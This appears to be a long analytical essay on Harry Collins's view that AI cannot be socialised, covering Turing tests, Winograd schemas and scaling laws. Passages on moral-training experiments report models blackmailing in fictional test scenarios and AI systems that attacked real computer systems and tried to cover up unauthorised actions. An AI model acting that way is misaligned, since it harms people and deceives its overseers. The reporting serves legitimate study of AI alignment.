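| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | About 1% |

Training on good examples alone did surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that included ethical reasoning worked much better. The advice data was very unlike the tests, because the user had the dilemma and the model only talked about it, yet it worked as well as a reasoning dataset 28 times its size. After training on the advice data, the model mostly stopped doing harm when it had the chance to act.

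Claude produced these lessons with little help from hired raters. It wrote the users' questions, drafted the answers, and then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, including the character's reasons and feelings. In related experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents survived later training with rewards.

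None of this should have happened if correction only inserted particular judgements. But the tests covered only three kinds of fictional wrongdoing, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour their tests would miss. One of their own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives another reason for caution. It had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models that hadn't trained on such dilemmas.

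Another of their findings fits Collins's argument. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Their values seemed to belong partly to a character they were playing, whereas a well-brought-up person has the same values whether or not a question uses their name.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at the same company, was gloomier. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions AI systems, including Claude, that had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

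The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and his colleagues found that some training carried over well and some badly, and their best method could be an exception. Lindsey's post explains a team's priorities rather than reporting an experiment, so it is weaker evidence about any particular method, but it is more recent and covers far more than three tests. Together they suggest that moral training can carry over to situations very different from those in the training, but that developers can't yet reliably predict when it will.

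Human upbringing is also less reliable than Collins's argument implies. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted their honesty in another. Most of these children presumably had the primary socialisation that models lack, but it hadn't made them consistently honest. Models may be less consistent than the children were, but nobody has made the comparison.

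In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether early learning forms a base for later lessons. Between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning, they added a stage that trained a model on synthetic documents discussing the values its developers intended. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on the documents used in the added stage. At least for models, this supports Collins's second step, that what a learner picks up first affects what it takes from later correction. It counts against his fourth step, because the base here was more text.

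### Raising a machine in a family

Collins proposes that people who want to build a machine with a human-like moral compass should raise it in an ordinary family, much as researchers once did with apes. In 1966, the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising the chimpanzee Washoe in a trailer behind their house in Nevada, among people who used sign language. Another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, spent his early life with a family in Manhattan in the 1970s. Each learned over a hundred signs. But Herbert Terrace, who ran the Nim project, concluded from the videotapes that Nim was mostly echoing his teachers and had not learned to make sentences.

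Collins thinks the apes almost certainly failed because they had the wrong kind of brain and the wrong anatomy for speech. The brain must be the main reason, since the researchers chose sign language to get around the anatomy. He considers computers more promising, provided they can understand speech and recognise objects, and leading models can now do both.

He also argues, against common sense, that the upbringing should be narrow. A family protects a child from most of the world's opinions until the child has some means of judging them. He doesn't promise that the method would work, but he says it is "hard to see how any other approach could work". The results with advice and stories make that claim look too strong.

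The proposal is also hard to carry out, because a family can't talk enough to train a language model from scratch. Developers could start with a pretrained model, but it would already have been trained on text from the internet, so the family's teaching would just be another form of retrospective socialisation. To give a machine a real primary socialisation, developers would need one that can learn from about as little language as a child does.

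Wai Keen Vong and colleagues took a small step towards this in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking life. Their network learned by matching the video with what people were saying at the time. In a test of 22 words, it picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. So a fairly generic network can learn some names for things from one child's surroundings, which is where Collins thinks the sense of truth begins. But the network learned only from recordings, with nobody to show approval when it was right, and learning names for things is still far from learning not to lie.

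The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, does something similar for language. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), its two main tracks limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words, while current large models train on trillions. A child hears roughly 100 million words by about age 12. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track for this year covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

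So far, imitating a child's surroundings has helped language models less than one might expect. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a model communicative. The winner of a 2025 ranking of models trained on 10 million words owed its distinctive feature to engineering. It learned by filling in hidden words, and its makers changed the pattern of hidden words during training, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

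None of this refutes Collins. The competition's standard tests mostly cover language and general knowledge, and a model could do badly at grammar while learning something about honesty. Most entrants also train on a fixed corpus, though one track has let a small model learn by interacting with a larger one. These systems are still much too weak to test whether an upbringing would give them better morals.

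### Who chooses the values

Collins says that even if correction worked perfectly, somebody would have to decide what it should contain. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it wanted default behaviour to reflect "a wide swath of users' values", with public input on the limits. Collins asks who decides which public to consult. He thought that in practice the choice lay with the wealthy founders of AI companies, and he pointed to Elon Musk, who bought Twitter and restored Donald Trump's account. He writes that such decisions shouldn't depend on the whims of the rich, whether or not one thinks Musk was wrong. Another buyer could take over an AI company, or a hacker could get into its models.

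Parents also choose their children's values without asking the public, but there are millions of families and each has only a small influence. A company that trains one model for millions of users has far more influence. Collins fears that models will eventually socialise people, rather than people socialising models.

The "hidden controllers" he wrote of are now less hidden, at least at Anthropic. The company publishes its constitution and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. The people who wrote it are also fairly easy to find. One of them, Joe Carlsmith, discussed how to write such documents at Yale Law School (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). Publication lets outsiders object, as Sibarium did in an article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon* that criticised the people who shape Claude's values. But readers can't vote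 on the text, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

Companies could give the public a larger part in choosing the principles they train chatbots on. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on such principles, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The experiment showed that this is feasible, though a thousand Americans are a small share of the people who use these systems.

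Declining to choose wouldn't solve the problem either, because an uncorrected model would still have tendencies from its corpus, which overrepresents some societies and the most vocal people in them. A family upbringing wouldn't solve it, since somebody would have to choose the family, and copies of the machine could end up in millions of other homes.

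## Tests of whether a machine grasps social context

If a machine were raised in a family, Collins would judge the result by talking to it. He thinks a group's members can recognise one another by their talk, as they did in the human Imitation Games, and that a machine's talk would likewise show whether it had absorbed the group's sense of context. He looks above all for repair, the skill his calculator lacked when it gave his height to a tenth of a millimetre.

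Repairing text also requires knowing which errors to leave alone. In the sentence "My son always writes 'wierd' instead of 'weird'", a spell-checker that corrects "wierd" ruins the meaning, while a human editor would leave it. The same editor would correct that misspelling in a job application. A list of correct spellings isn't enough to handle both cases, because the right treatment depends on what the writer is trying to do.

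Collins (1997), in *The editing test for the deep problem of AI*, proposed testing whether a machine grasps social context by comparing how well people and computers edit short pieces of faulty text. He called the difference he expected between them "interpretative asymmetry". He argued that all the problems of AI were forms of one problem: how to build a computer that learns from its surroundings, including social ones, as humans do. He therefore thought editing would show whether anyone had solved that problem, and that short typed passages would be "quite enough" for the test.

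That last claim is now awkward for him. Current chatbots edit short passages well, including sentences like the one about "wierd", so someone could argue that they have solved the deep problem, or nearly solved it, by the 1997 standard. But a few easy examples don't amount to the test he proposed. A fair trial would need new passages from people who are good at setting traps, and human editors for comparison.

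### What makes a Turing test demanding

Collins later proposed a more demanding Turing test than editing, in which skilled judges use their extra time to probe for a grasp of social context. He also wants the judges to use broken speech. Baum adds that they must be free to ask about a wide range of subjects.

A short test with ordinary judges proves little. In a few minutes a program has to produce only a handful of replies, and most of them can be small talk. When a reply is unclear, the judges make sense of it as they would a friend's, supplying a meaning that the program may not have had. A program can also give judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. In 2014 the organisers of one event announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) suspect that the judges made allowances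 for his age and background.

In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) quotes Turing's condition that the judge "should not be expert about machines" and argues that language models have passed the test, since ordinary people can take them for human. He reads Turing's game as a half-serious challenge to people who were sure of human superiority, rather than as a plan for an experiment. If he is right, a machine can pass Turing's test and fail Collins's, because the two men were asking about different things.

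Turing cared how a machine acquired its abilities, and hoped people would bring up "child machines". Gonçalves quotes a 1951 talk in which Turing warned against arranging a machine's education so that it grew into a form its makers had planned. He thought this would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". The warning is relevant to modern tests, in which researchers often write the model a detailed character to play.

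A bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor gives an idea of how long a serious Turing test might be. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass by 2029, and they published the rules as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges will each interview the computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each interview, for a total of 24 hours according to the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* Collins told Richards that he admired Kurzweil for recognising that no computer had passed yet, but could not foresee how one would pass a good enough test by 2029.

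### The trophy and the suitcase

Collins also recommends quick tests that readers can try on their own phones, which he calls "disenchantment devices". The best known uses this sentence:

*The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too big.*

Here "it" is obviously the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. English uses the same pronoun either way, but a French translator has to choose. *Trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine, so the first sentence needs *il était trop grand* and the second needs *elle était trop petite*. When Collins gave both sentences to Google Translate, it used the masculine pronoun in both, so the second translation meant that the trophy was too small to fit.

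Collins blamed the mistake on ignorance of "the social world of trophies and suitcases", which he thought the internet did not represent at the time. This seems wrong, because a translator only has to know that things must be smaller than their containers to get the pronoun right, and toddlers learn that from cups and blocks, presumably in every society. An older example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd is a better test of social knowledge. In 1972 he wrote about city councillors who refused some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. A reader has to know something about councils and protests to tell who "they" are.

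Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern turned such pairs into a formal challenge in 2012, as an alternative to the Turing test, and named them Winograd schemas. The two sentences differ by a word or so, which changes what the pronoun refers to. The answer should be obvious to people but hard to work out from how often words occur together. A program can't pass by making small talk or winning over a judge, and one that guesses gets about half of the answers right.

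The first contest took place in New York in 2016. The opening round had 60 questions about pronouns, some with more than two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 45%. The best program scored 58%. Entrants needed 90% to reach the second round, and none did.

Language models then made rapid progress, partly through a simple method. A researcher replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn, giving "because the trophy was too small" and "because the suitcase was too small", and picks the version the model gives the higher probability. With larger models and some extra training on similar sentences, accuracy passed 90% in 2019. Davis told Collins about the breakthrough in September 2020, and in 2023 he, Morgenstern and others published "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". The original schemas are now too easy to distinguish between strong models, and current chatbots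 translate both trophy sentences correctly.

Collins noted that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, acknowledged the trophy problem but expected the techniques of the time to solve it eventually, which they did.

Collins was unmoved by the 90% figure. He wrote that humans normally score about 100%, so the remaining gap was one of quality and not just quantity. He suspected that engineers had patched the problem rather than solved it. But when David Bender tested people on the schemas in 2015, they got about 92% right, and a gap of two points is hard to treat as a difference in quality.

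His better reply is that the trophy problem stands for an "indefinite number of new examples" that people can invent or that arise as language changes. Anyone who writes about an example also puts its answer on the internet, so a model's success with it proves very little. *WinoWhat* (2025) gives this some support. It reworded sentences from WinoGrande, a much larger collection of such problems, and the models it tested did worse on the new wordings.

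Still, the reply commits Collins to predicting that models will do badly on unpublished examples. If somebody writes a few hundred new schemas and a model matches people on them, he can't save the argument by pointing out that there are infinitely many more, since nobody has tested a human on every possible sentence either. He could instead name a different kind of problem, as he did in 2021 when he mentioned other simple language questions that models then got wrong. He admits that something has gone wrong if critics keep changing the test, though he blames enthusiasts for not saying first what their machines still can't do.

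### "I field at short leg"

Another of Collins's devices comes closer to social knowledge. "I field at short leg" is an ordinary remark in cricket, where short leg is a fielding position very close to the batter. Collins had Google Translate put it into another language and back into English. Baum reports these results from the book:

| Language in between | English that came back |
|---|---|
| Hindi | I field at short leg |
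| Afrikaans | I field at short leg |
| French | I plant with short leg |
| Chinese | I'm on short legs |

Hindi and Afrikaans are spoken in cricketing countries, so their speakers have a settled way of saying this, and the program had learned it from their texts. Baum tried Chinese again in 2020 and got "I am in short leg field". Baum, an American, doesn't know what a short leg is, but he could tell the translation was wrong because it had turned the verb "field" into a noun. He blamed the program's lack of any internal model of grammar, let alone of cricket.

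The pattern fits Collins's picture of groups and their languages well. It also fits the opposite view, since the program had picked up from text alone how Hindi speakers talk about a cricket match. The French failure is less telling than it looks, because a Parisian translator who had never seen cricket might also go wrong. A better translator would probably keep the English term and explain it, which a current chatbot can also do. The sentence did expose a weakness in the translation software of its day, which had to produce something even when one of the languages had no words for the idea.

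### Five minutes, then fifteen

The most widely reported Turing tests of language models are in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), whose five-minute results were first released in 2025. An earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had judges talk to one witness at a time. They took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time and real people for humans 71% of the time, but they may have been inclined to call any witness human. In the three-party version, a judge talks to a person and a machine at once on a split screen and has to pick the human, so the judge cannot call both human.

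The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers. They spent half the time as judges and half as the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The minimal prompt explained the game and told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also ran ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could spot a weak machine.

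A later study recruited new volunteers from Prolific, and every conversation lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 instead. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, where 50% means that judges couldn't tell the two apart.

| System | Prompt | Minutes | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 69% | 76% |
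| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 5 | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 5 | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 5 | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 5 | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | Its own script | 5 | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 15 | – | 56% |
| ELIZA | Its own script | 15 | – | 17% |

With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of its games overall. Judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and the persona fit that idea better than many real people did, so the win rate doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was more human than they were. Some judges chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done better if they, too, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

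These results show that a language model can pass for a stranger in a short chat, but the test was easy by Collins's standards. The typical five-minute conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge, and even the 15-minute ones had only 22. The judges were not experts and had no training. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and checked whether the witness knew about its surroundings, such as the weather, in only 13%.

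The prompt matters even more for Collins's argument. Besides a character, the researchers gave the models news from after their pretraining and, for the games with students, a list of current psychology courses. A member of a group learns such things by taking part in it. Here somebody collected the social context and typed it in, which is a mild case of Turing's man inside the machine. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Both points are fair, but neither explains how a model would learn next month's campus news by itself.

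Two results fit Collins's expectations quite well. Students were better judges than the Prolific volunteers, perhaps because they shared slang and lunch spots with the human witnesses. Judges did best when they told the witness to ignore its instructions or wrote something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes. Collins would have suggested testing with broken input of this kind. However, few judges tried either approach, and those who did may simply have been better judges.

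### More time and better-informed judges

Temtsin and colleagues let judges at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand question a person and GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they liked. The judges took about 14 minutes on average and identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. Following Turing's original plan, the team also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, and the judges were right in only 16 of them.

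The researchers conclude that reports of machines passing are premature and that short time limits may explain them. Their figures give that explanation little support, since game length had no detectable effect on whether the judge was right. The model is a more likely reason for the different results. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the researchers gave it the rather odd instruction to answer in formal language while making human-style grammatical errors. In San Diego, GPT-4o with a minimal prompt also lost badly, even though its games lasted only five minutes.

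A test in Finland came closer to what Collins has in mind, since Segersven and Henttonen work in the tradition of his Imitation Games. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), they expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because Finnish is a small language online, everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish, and even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had found it hard to pass as majority Finns in earlier games. To keep their own knowledge of Finland out of the prompt, they described the experiment to the model and had it write its own instructions, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the human's.

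They scored the 36 judges with a measure that Collins and Evans had used, counting very unsure verdicts as undecided:

ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio would be 1 if every judge were right and about 0 if they all guessed. At the end of their games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03.

The judges went wrong mainly because of language. Sixteen of them treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, in 23 judgements, of which two were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In games between people, a slightly wrong way of talking has been the best clue that someone is an outsider. In this test, the way the machine talked led judges to mistake it for a human, because they didn't expect a machine to manage slang. They did somewhat better when they asked about memories, tastes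 and feelings, or looked for known weaknesses of language models.

This is a real difficulty for Collins, who holds that people learn a group's way of talking by living with it. The model's everyday Finnish was good enough to fool Finns, although it had never lived in Finland and its prompt was not written by Finnish experts. Collins has two reasonable answers. The first is that the questioning was brief. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each player was also answering someone else's questions, and the typical judge asked only five. The second is that the sample is small. Given how much the scores varied, the true ratio could be as high as about 0.36, which would mean that judges are right roughly two times in three.

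A skilled judge in a demanding test needs to know both the group and the machine. The Finnish judges knew Finland well, but many had an outdated idea of what machines can do. Turing deliberately excluded knowledge of the machine, and Collins's own test of passing as a physicist never required it.

Specialist groups may be harder to imitate than nations. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test that Segersven ran with Ilkka Arminen among rock climbers. The model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This fits Dreyfus's view, since climbers know these things through the body. It is a problem for Collins, who thinks that people who never climb can gain such understanding through fluent talk. But the test covered only one model and one sport. In San Diego, questions about human experiences such as being in love were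 among the least useful for identifying the machine, probably because so many people have written about them. Fear on a particular kind of rock face is a narrower subject, so a model may have less writing to learn from.

Judges can also know the person being imitated. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one author's private messages to build a system that imitated that author. The judges, 20 of the author's friends and colleagues, chatted for up to ten minutes with the system and the real author in the same chat room, and 13 picked the author. Guessing would produce a result at least that lopsided about a quarter of the time, so the study doesn't show whether friends can tell the two apart. In another ten rounds, the system competed with friends of the author who were also imitating the author, and judges preferred the system in seven.

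This test was less demanding than it sounds because the rules removed the hardest part. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and judges could not ask about shared memories. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a person they knew. Current methods failed when acquaintances were the judges and did far better when strangers were. Collins would expect roughly this result, since acquaintances, unlike strangers, have been taking part in the person's life.

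None of these tests combined long questioning, judges who knew both the group and the machines, and a serious effort to use broken or context-bound speech. Jones and Bergen say that tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, have yet to be done. Until somebody runs such a demanding test on a current model, Collins can say that no machine has passed one, but not that any has failed.

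### Judges that are not people

Software can sometimes tell machine text from human text when readers can't. In 2025 Nicolò Pagan, Petter Törnberg and colleagues had nine openly available models write replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell those replies from real users' replies. The classifier was right about 70% to 80% of the time, even after the researchers tried several ways to make the models sound more natural. Emotional tone was one of the main differences, and larger models were no more human-like than smaller ones.

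This could give Collins some support, but the method meets hardly any of his conditions, because nobody asks the model anything. A statistical difference in tone also needn't be a social failing. Software could probably distinguish Scots' posts from Australians', though both groups are fully socialised. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has a similar limit. It tests language models as judges, using 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. Because the conversations are over, the models can't follow up suspicious answers and must rely on the questions the human judges asked.

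### When the context is not enough

People can usually repair what they hear without asking the speaker to say it again, but when the context doesn't settle what the speaker meant, a competent listener asks. In a 2024 paper, Omar Shaikh and colleagues studied how often language models do this. They took conversations between people, such as lessons and emotional-support sessions, and had models write the next turn. They then counted what they call grounding acts, in which a speaker asks for clarification, checks that the other person has understood, or follows up on what was said. The models' turns contained 77.5% fewer of these than the humans' turns.

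A second paper, from 2025, looked at records of people using chatbots. The models were three times less likely than their users to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up question. Early misunderstandings also tended to predict a later breakdown in the conversation. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the person wants something and so has more reason to clarify. But the result agrees with the first study, in which the models took the place of human speakers.

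In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues took tasks that models could do well from a single complete instruction, including programming and arithmetic problems, and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user revealed roughly one piece per turn. For example, someone might ask how long a drive will take, then say that it is 120 miles, then that the car will average 60 miles an hour, and finally that there will be a half-hour stop. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 39% lower than with the complete instruction.

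When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the splitting itself did not cause the lower scores. They also ran each task many times to separate a model's performance on good runs from how much its runs varied. Scores on good runs fell by only about 15%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but they often guessed at the missing facts, gave a full answer too early, and then kept parts of it after the user had supplied the real facts.

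By Collins's definition the models were doing repair, since they filled the gaps from context without asking, but they did too much of it. A travel agent who hears "How long will the drive take?" asks where the customer is going, because the agent knows that nothing said so far could answer the question. The models' failure to ask is much the same as the tendency to answer that Collins and Thorne complain about, and here it harms the conversation as well as factual accuracy.

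The 39% drop comes with several caveats. The simulated user was a language model that kept supplying facts and didn't object to premature answers, whereas a real customer might have. The study didn't compare the models with human helpers, and people also cling to first guesses. The models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since trained their successors on much longer tasks, so the drop could be much smaller today.

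Training seems to be part of the problem, which suggests that different training could help. In their first paper, Shaikh and colleagues found that training on people's preferences made models produce fewer grounding acts. Raters who see one reply at a time often prefer a full answer over a clarifying question, even when the question would have led to a better answer two turns later. To train CollabLLM, a 2025 system, Shirley Wu and colleagues simulated how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewarded the model for replies that led to a good final result. In a study with 201 people, CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent on their tasks by 10.4%.

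## The argument that small steps will not be enough

CollabLLM became better at conversation because its makers changed what they rewarded in training, which is about as small a step as AI developers take. Collins's second premise is that no series of such steps will embed a computer in human society. He has given several reasons for this, but he never said exactly which steps he meant, and developers have taken many since 2018.

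### What counts as a small step

Progress is incremental if it comes from more data, more computing power and refinements of existing methods, without a new kind of method. People who accept that definition can still disagree about what makes a method new, and most of the big advances since 2018 could be classed as incremental or not.

| Addition | When | Why it looks incremental | Why it looks new |
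|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers at scale | From 2018 | The design dates from 2017, and later models were mainly bigger | Larger models could pick up a task from a few examples |
| Post-training on human ratings | 2022, for chatbots | It adjusts the weights of the same network | People's judgements of the model's own answers enter the training |
| Tools | 2023 | The network itself doesn't change | A model can look up things written after its pretraining |
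| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 2024 | Reinforcement learning is decades old | The model learns from its own attempts as well as from human text |

The transformer is a network design that calculates how strongly each word in a passage bears on the others. Collins said in 2024 that he wished he understood it. OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, had 117 million weights. GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model writes out its working on a problem, such as a mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answer. Training then makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. A model with tools can write a search query or a calculation, which ordinary software carries out, and then use the result in its reply.

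If "current techniques" means deep learning exactly as it stood in 2018, Premise 2 is probably true. But then it rules out very little, because no leading developer still uses only those methods.

If the phrase means neural networks in general, everything in the table is a refinement and the premise is a much stronger claim. Sublime (2025) argues similarly in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks have too many limitations to be good candidates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Baum also read Collins as saying that deep learning is "fundamentally incapable" of human-level intelligence. Collins no longer seems to go that far. In 2024 he wrote that raising a machine in a family would need "some advance in neural net technology", so he apparently thought neural networks might reach human-level intelligence.

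The phrase could also mean whatever techniques exist at the time of speaking. Premise 2 would then refer to different techniques each year, and nobody could ever refute it. No year's work since 2018 broke completely with the previous year's, yet the systems of 2026 are very different from those of 2018. A critic could call every step too small until a machine passed a demanding test, and then call the last step a breakthrough.

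Collins told Richards that the breakthrough he had in mind would come from people trying to make social machines, which could lead to a similar problem. If a method counts as new only when it allows a machine to be socialised, premise 2 is true but uninformative, because it means only that progress which doesn't allow machines to be socialised won't socialise them.

The premise is most worth testing if "current techniques" covers neural networks that learn by adjusting weights and the additions in the table, since this is roughly what builders and critics disagree about. Even on this reading, progress has come from more than size. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* points out that reasoning models and tool use arrived after GPT-4, when some researchers already felt that something more was needed. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that about half of the company's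 effort goes into scaling.

### Why Collins expected small steps to fail

Collins thinks small steps will not be enough mainly because Level II and Level III differ in kind, since only a Level III machine does its share of the repair. Even with a better calculator, Collins would still have to round off his height himself.

But a difference in kind between two stages doesn't rule out getting from one to the other in small steps. Toddlers can't do much repair and rely on patient parents to work out what they mean. Some years later the same children cope with mumbling, sarcasm and half-finished sentences, and nobody could name the day this began. Collins would answer that the children took those steps inside a family. That is fair, but it makes his case depend on whether machines lack the right surroundings, not on the size of the gap.

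His next reason is that engineers patch particular failures while society keeps producing new ones. A referee for his 2024 paper complained that it was already out of date, because the referee had tried a newer ChatGPT and it did not attribute invented books to Collins. Collins replied that the developers could have added a module that checked titles against lists of real books. This would have fixed his example without changing ChatGPT's tendency to make things up. Three years earlier, Collins had written that engineering solutions in open domains would always be "a matter of more and more Band-aids".

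The argument works well against a fix that covers only listed cases, but less well against training that carries over to cases nobody listed, as the models' knowledge of norms seems to do for jigsaw puzzles in lifts. People also often fail in new situations, so a machine can fail and still count as Level III if it fails about as often as people do and in similar ways. Collins partly accepts this when he predicts that machines with built-in knowledge will have "unhuman-like" failures. The important test is whether each generation of machines does better on fresh problems than the last, and a list of new failures can't settle that by itself.

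He also thinks that builders are wrong to try to copy a brain, because they need a machine that can be socialised. As Timms summarised the complaint, nobody designed current deep learning to use language as flexibly as people do.

However, programs pretrained only to predict text have acquired a good deal of knowledge about funerals. Collins and Thorne even describe the success of language models as a triumph for the sociology of knowledge, because neural nets "come much closer" than earlier AI to being embedded in human societies. If so, engineers got closer to socialisation without trying to, which makes it harder to argue that they can't get any further until they change their aim.

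### Monkeys, rockets and the Moon

Hubert Dreyfus thought it was a mistake to treat every improvement as progress towards real intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Climbing brings the monkey several metres closer to the Moon, but better climbing will never get it there.

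In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) of the Santa Fe Institute described four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and GPT-3 each as a step towards general intelligence. Following Dreyfus, Mitchell thought the obstacle on this supposed continuum had always been common sense. She could also point to a long line of failed forecasts, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

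Mitchell's examples are not equally good. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it fits the monkey comparison well. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each, and two early replies to Mitchell objected to its inclusion. Richard Ngo (2021), in a forum discussion of the paper, thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, partly because it could learn a task from a few examples. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* agreed that the fallacy is real but called GPT-3 "kinda general", and gave rough guesses of 1% of general intelligence for GPT-3 and 0.001% for a chess program. Those numbers don't help much, because giving a percentage assumes the continuum that Mitchell doubts.

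Later events supported the replies. Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder than people expected. ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later and used a descendant of GPT-3. GPT-3 had therefore been a real step towards fluent conversation. It is less clear whether it was also a step towards embedding, since someone can talk fluently without being part of the society around them.

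In 2021 Collins changed Dreyfus's comparison, writing that with deep learning "we have taken a low altitude flight in a rocket". He meant that the Moon was still a long way off. But a rocket, unlike a tree, is the right sort of thing for getting there. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose 41 feet. Engineers landed people on the Moon 43 years later with much larger rockets that worked on the same principle, after solving many other problems. If the comparison is apt, it suggests that Premise 2 could be wrong.

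### Scaling laws

The case for small steps relies heavily on scaling laws, formulas for how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers increase its size and its training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential ones in 2020. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this version:

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the average penalty, −log *p*, that a model receives per token in pretraining. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

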